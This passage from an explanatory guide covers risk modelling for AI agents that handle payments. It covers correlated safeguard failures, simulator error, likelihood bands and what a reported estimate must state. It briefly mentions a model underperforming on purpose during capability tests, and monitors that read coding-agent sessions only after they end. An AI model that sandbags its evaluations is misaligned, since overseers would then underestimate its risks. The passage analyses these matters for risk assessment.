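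A risk model can include the shared cause as a separate event that affects both safeguards. Suppose a tenth of fake invoices are so convincing that any agent running on a certain model misses 90% of them, and 1.1% of the rest. Each agent then misses about 10% of fake invoices overall. The chance that two such agents both miss the same fake invoice is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.011², or about 8%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

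When quantities vary together but nobody can name the cause, an analyst can link them with a copula, a function that models the relationship without changing their individual distributions. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes this for workflows in which AI handles some stages, such as forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. The analyst then has to estimate how strongly each pair of quantities is related. Jackson and colleagues point out that five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and that the extra estimates may be too uncertain to be worth including. Most current models assume the quantities are independent.

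Simulating all 40 agents together includes the causes of failure they share with each other, but not those they share with people outside the simulator. Carlucci and colleagues describe a human reviewer who reads a coding agent's explanation along with its code, and so checks whether the code does what the agent intended instead of judging it independently. A manager who approves payments after reading an agent's reasons could make the same mistake. A single pressure can also weaken several safeguards at once. As workload increases, for example, staff may grant more exceptions, switch off alerts that rarely find anything, and review each case less carefully.

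Estimates can also share errors. If the simulated suppliers are too honest, the estimated event rates will be too low for all three classes of week. The Monte Carlo program should therefore draw one simulator-error factor per repetition and apply it to every class. If it drew three separate factors, the errors would partly cancel out and the range would be too narrow. SaferAI expects a similar problem if tests fail to show what a model can do, perhaps because the model underperforms on purpose. Many estimates would then be too low together, and the probability of such a failure could matter more than any other input.

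### What the bad payments would cost

The company's allowance for simulator error, a factor of ten in either direction, doubles the expected loss.

| Estimate used | Weekly probability | Expected events per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw simulated frequency | 0.8% | 0.42 | $20,800 |
| Weighted point estimate | 0.075% | 0.04 | $1,950 |
| Weighted, with Jeffreys priors | 0.20% | 0.10 | $5,200 |
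| The same, with simulator error | 0.40% | 0.21 | $10,400 |

The estimate in the last row goes into the risk model, together with its range. With the loss per payment fixed at $50,000, a Monte Carlo calculation gives a median of about $4,000 a year and a 95% range from roughly $300 to $60,000. There is a 63% chance that the true weekly rate is above the managers' limit of 0.1%, so the company can't claim to meet that limit.

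The range describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. In any one year, there is about an 86% chance of no bad payment, and each bad payment costs about $50,000. SaferAI's calculation likewise covers only uncertainty about the inputs. Including the variation between years requires a second loop that randomly draws the events in each year.

Among the simulated inputs, more data would be most useful for the event rate in routine weeks. Another 3,600 routine weeks without an event would halve the overall average, from 0.20% to 0.10%. At $20 per simulated week, these runs would cost $72,000, about seven years of expected losses, so the company would probably do better to spend the money on stronger payment controls. A developer selling the system to 200 such companies, with combined expected losses of about $2 million a year, could easily justify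 the runs.

More runs would not reduce the simulator error, which accounts for about three-quarters of the variance on a logarithmic scale, but a pilot could.

All these figures treat the 1,000 runs as independent. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.2, they provide less information, so the prior counts for more. The range then widens and the average rises to about 0.67% a week. The expected loss would be $17,500 before the allowance for simulator error.

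The $50,000 may also be too low if a few bad payments cause far larger losses than the rest. SaferAI acknowledges that its three-point estimates cover only uncertainty about the mean, so they probably understate risks with extreme losses. Perrier suggests mixing an ordinary distribution with a small chance of a much worse outcome. If one bad payment in 100 led to a loss of $2 million, the average loss would rise from $50,000 to $69,500. If the company has no good basis for such a probability, Srivastava would have it describe a severe but plausible case and ask whether it could survive it. A sensible case would be a fraudster who takes the register offline and bills all 40 agents in one afternoon.

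### Bands instead of exact figures

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses likelihood bands instead of exact figures. Assessors break a scenario into conditional steps, then place the result in a band, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Nearly every band covers a factor of ten. A table combines the likelihood band with one of six severity levels to give a risk level from 0 to 9.

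The bands suit unprecedented events, where a figure such as 0.20% would look more precise than it is. But a small change can move an estimate near a boundary into another band. The purchasing company's chance of at least one bad payment in a year is just under 10% before allowing for simulator error and about 14% after, which moves it into the highest band. The full range, from 0.6% to about 70%, covers parts of three bands, so reporting a single band would overstate what the company knows.

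Wisakanto and colleagues designed their scale for harm to society, and its lowest severity level starts at one death or $10 million in damage. To avoid underestimating risk, they keep the highest well-reasoned estimate when assessors disagree and report the highest risk level among related scenarios. This makes the worst risks easy to see, but the results can't be added up. If the purchasing company reported only its costliest class of week, it would leave out 44% of the expected loss.

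### Whether to multiply steps at all

Asking experts directly for the final risk may give a better answer than multiplying estimates for each step. SaferAI concedes that an expert who judges a whole outcome can draw on experience of how such attacks usually end, including by routes nobody has listed. Splitting the outcome into steps loses some of those routes, and experts may picture different attacks when they estimate different steps. Multiplication also treats the quantities as fixed, although a profitable attack will attract more attackers and lead victims to improve their defences. An expert judging the whole outcome may allow for these changes without modelling them.

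On the other hand, narrow questions are easier to think about, and separate steps show where experts disagree and which safeguard would help most. But even if experts agree on the steps, the model may combine them incorrectly. Many of these models also describe catastrophes that have never happened, so there are no outcomes to check either approach against.

The purchasing company can use both its risk model and the finance manager's judgment. Before showing the manager its result, it should ask how many bad payments the manager expects in the first year. If the manager expects two, about ten times the model's 0.21, the manager may know of a route to a bad payment that the model lacks. The company can then add that route, or add a "leak" term, a probability for all the routes it has not modelled. SaferAI's cyber models set this term to zero for simplicity.

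Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the loss, but if the same safeguard reduces it most in both, that may be enough to choose a safeguard. Jackson and colleagues also warn that many risk models in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. The company's $10,400, for example, covers only bad payments above $10,000, not every loss the agents might cause.

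A different objection is that chains of events miss harm that occurs when every part works as designed. Carlucci and colleagues argue that fault trees and event trees look for a component that fails or an event that sets off the accident. At the AI company they analysed, monitors read a coding agent's sessions only after the sessions end, so a warning may arrive when the code is already in use. A branch labelled "monitor fails" would not include this case, because the monitor worked as designed. They instead use systems-theoretic methods to examine who controls what, what information each controller receives, and how quickly it arrives.

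These methods can supply scenarios for a risk model. If the purchasing company finds that its fraud alerts arrive an hour after payments go out, it can build that delay into the simulator and count the consequences. Gradual changes are harder to include, because each simulated week starts with controls that nobody has relaxed yet.

### What the EU's code asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to model systemic (large-scale) risks and estimate their probability and severity, using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define these methods and that experts have not agreed on what they are. A developer could submit a numerical estimate, such as a probability distribution, or a qualitative one, such as a rating of "moderate". Bad payments at one company are far too small to count as a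 systemic risk, but a developer that uses agent simulations to estimate larger harms will face the same choices as the purchasing company. Jackson and colleagues suggest that developers may need cautious, upper-end estimates to compare a risk with a limit, but that rougher estimates may be enough to decide which safeguards to improve first.

### What a reported estimate must state

To judge a reported probability, a reader needs to know:

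- **Event and exposure:** what counts as the event, what the probability is "per", how many agents were running, and for how long.
- **System:** the model version, prompts, tools, permissions and controls, and the date or change after which the estimate no longer applies.
- **Counts:** the events, runs and distinct scenarios in each class, and how the graders' errors were measured.
- **Weights:** how the testers chose the scenarios, and where the real-world share of each class comes from.
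- **Uncertainty:** the interval, the prior, the allowance for correlated runs, and the allowance for simulator error with the evidence behind it.
- **Safeguards:** which ones the simulated rate already includes, which ones the risk model adds, and whether they could fail together.
- **Other terms:** the sources for the starting frequency and the harm.
- **Omissions:** the harms and routes left out, and whether the result is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound.
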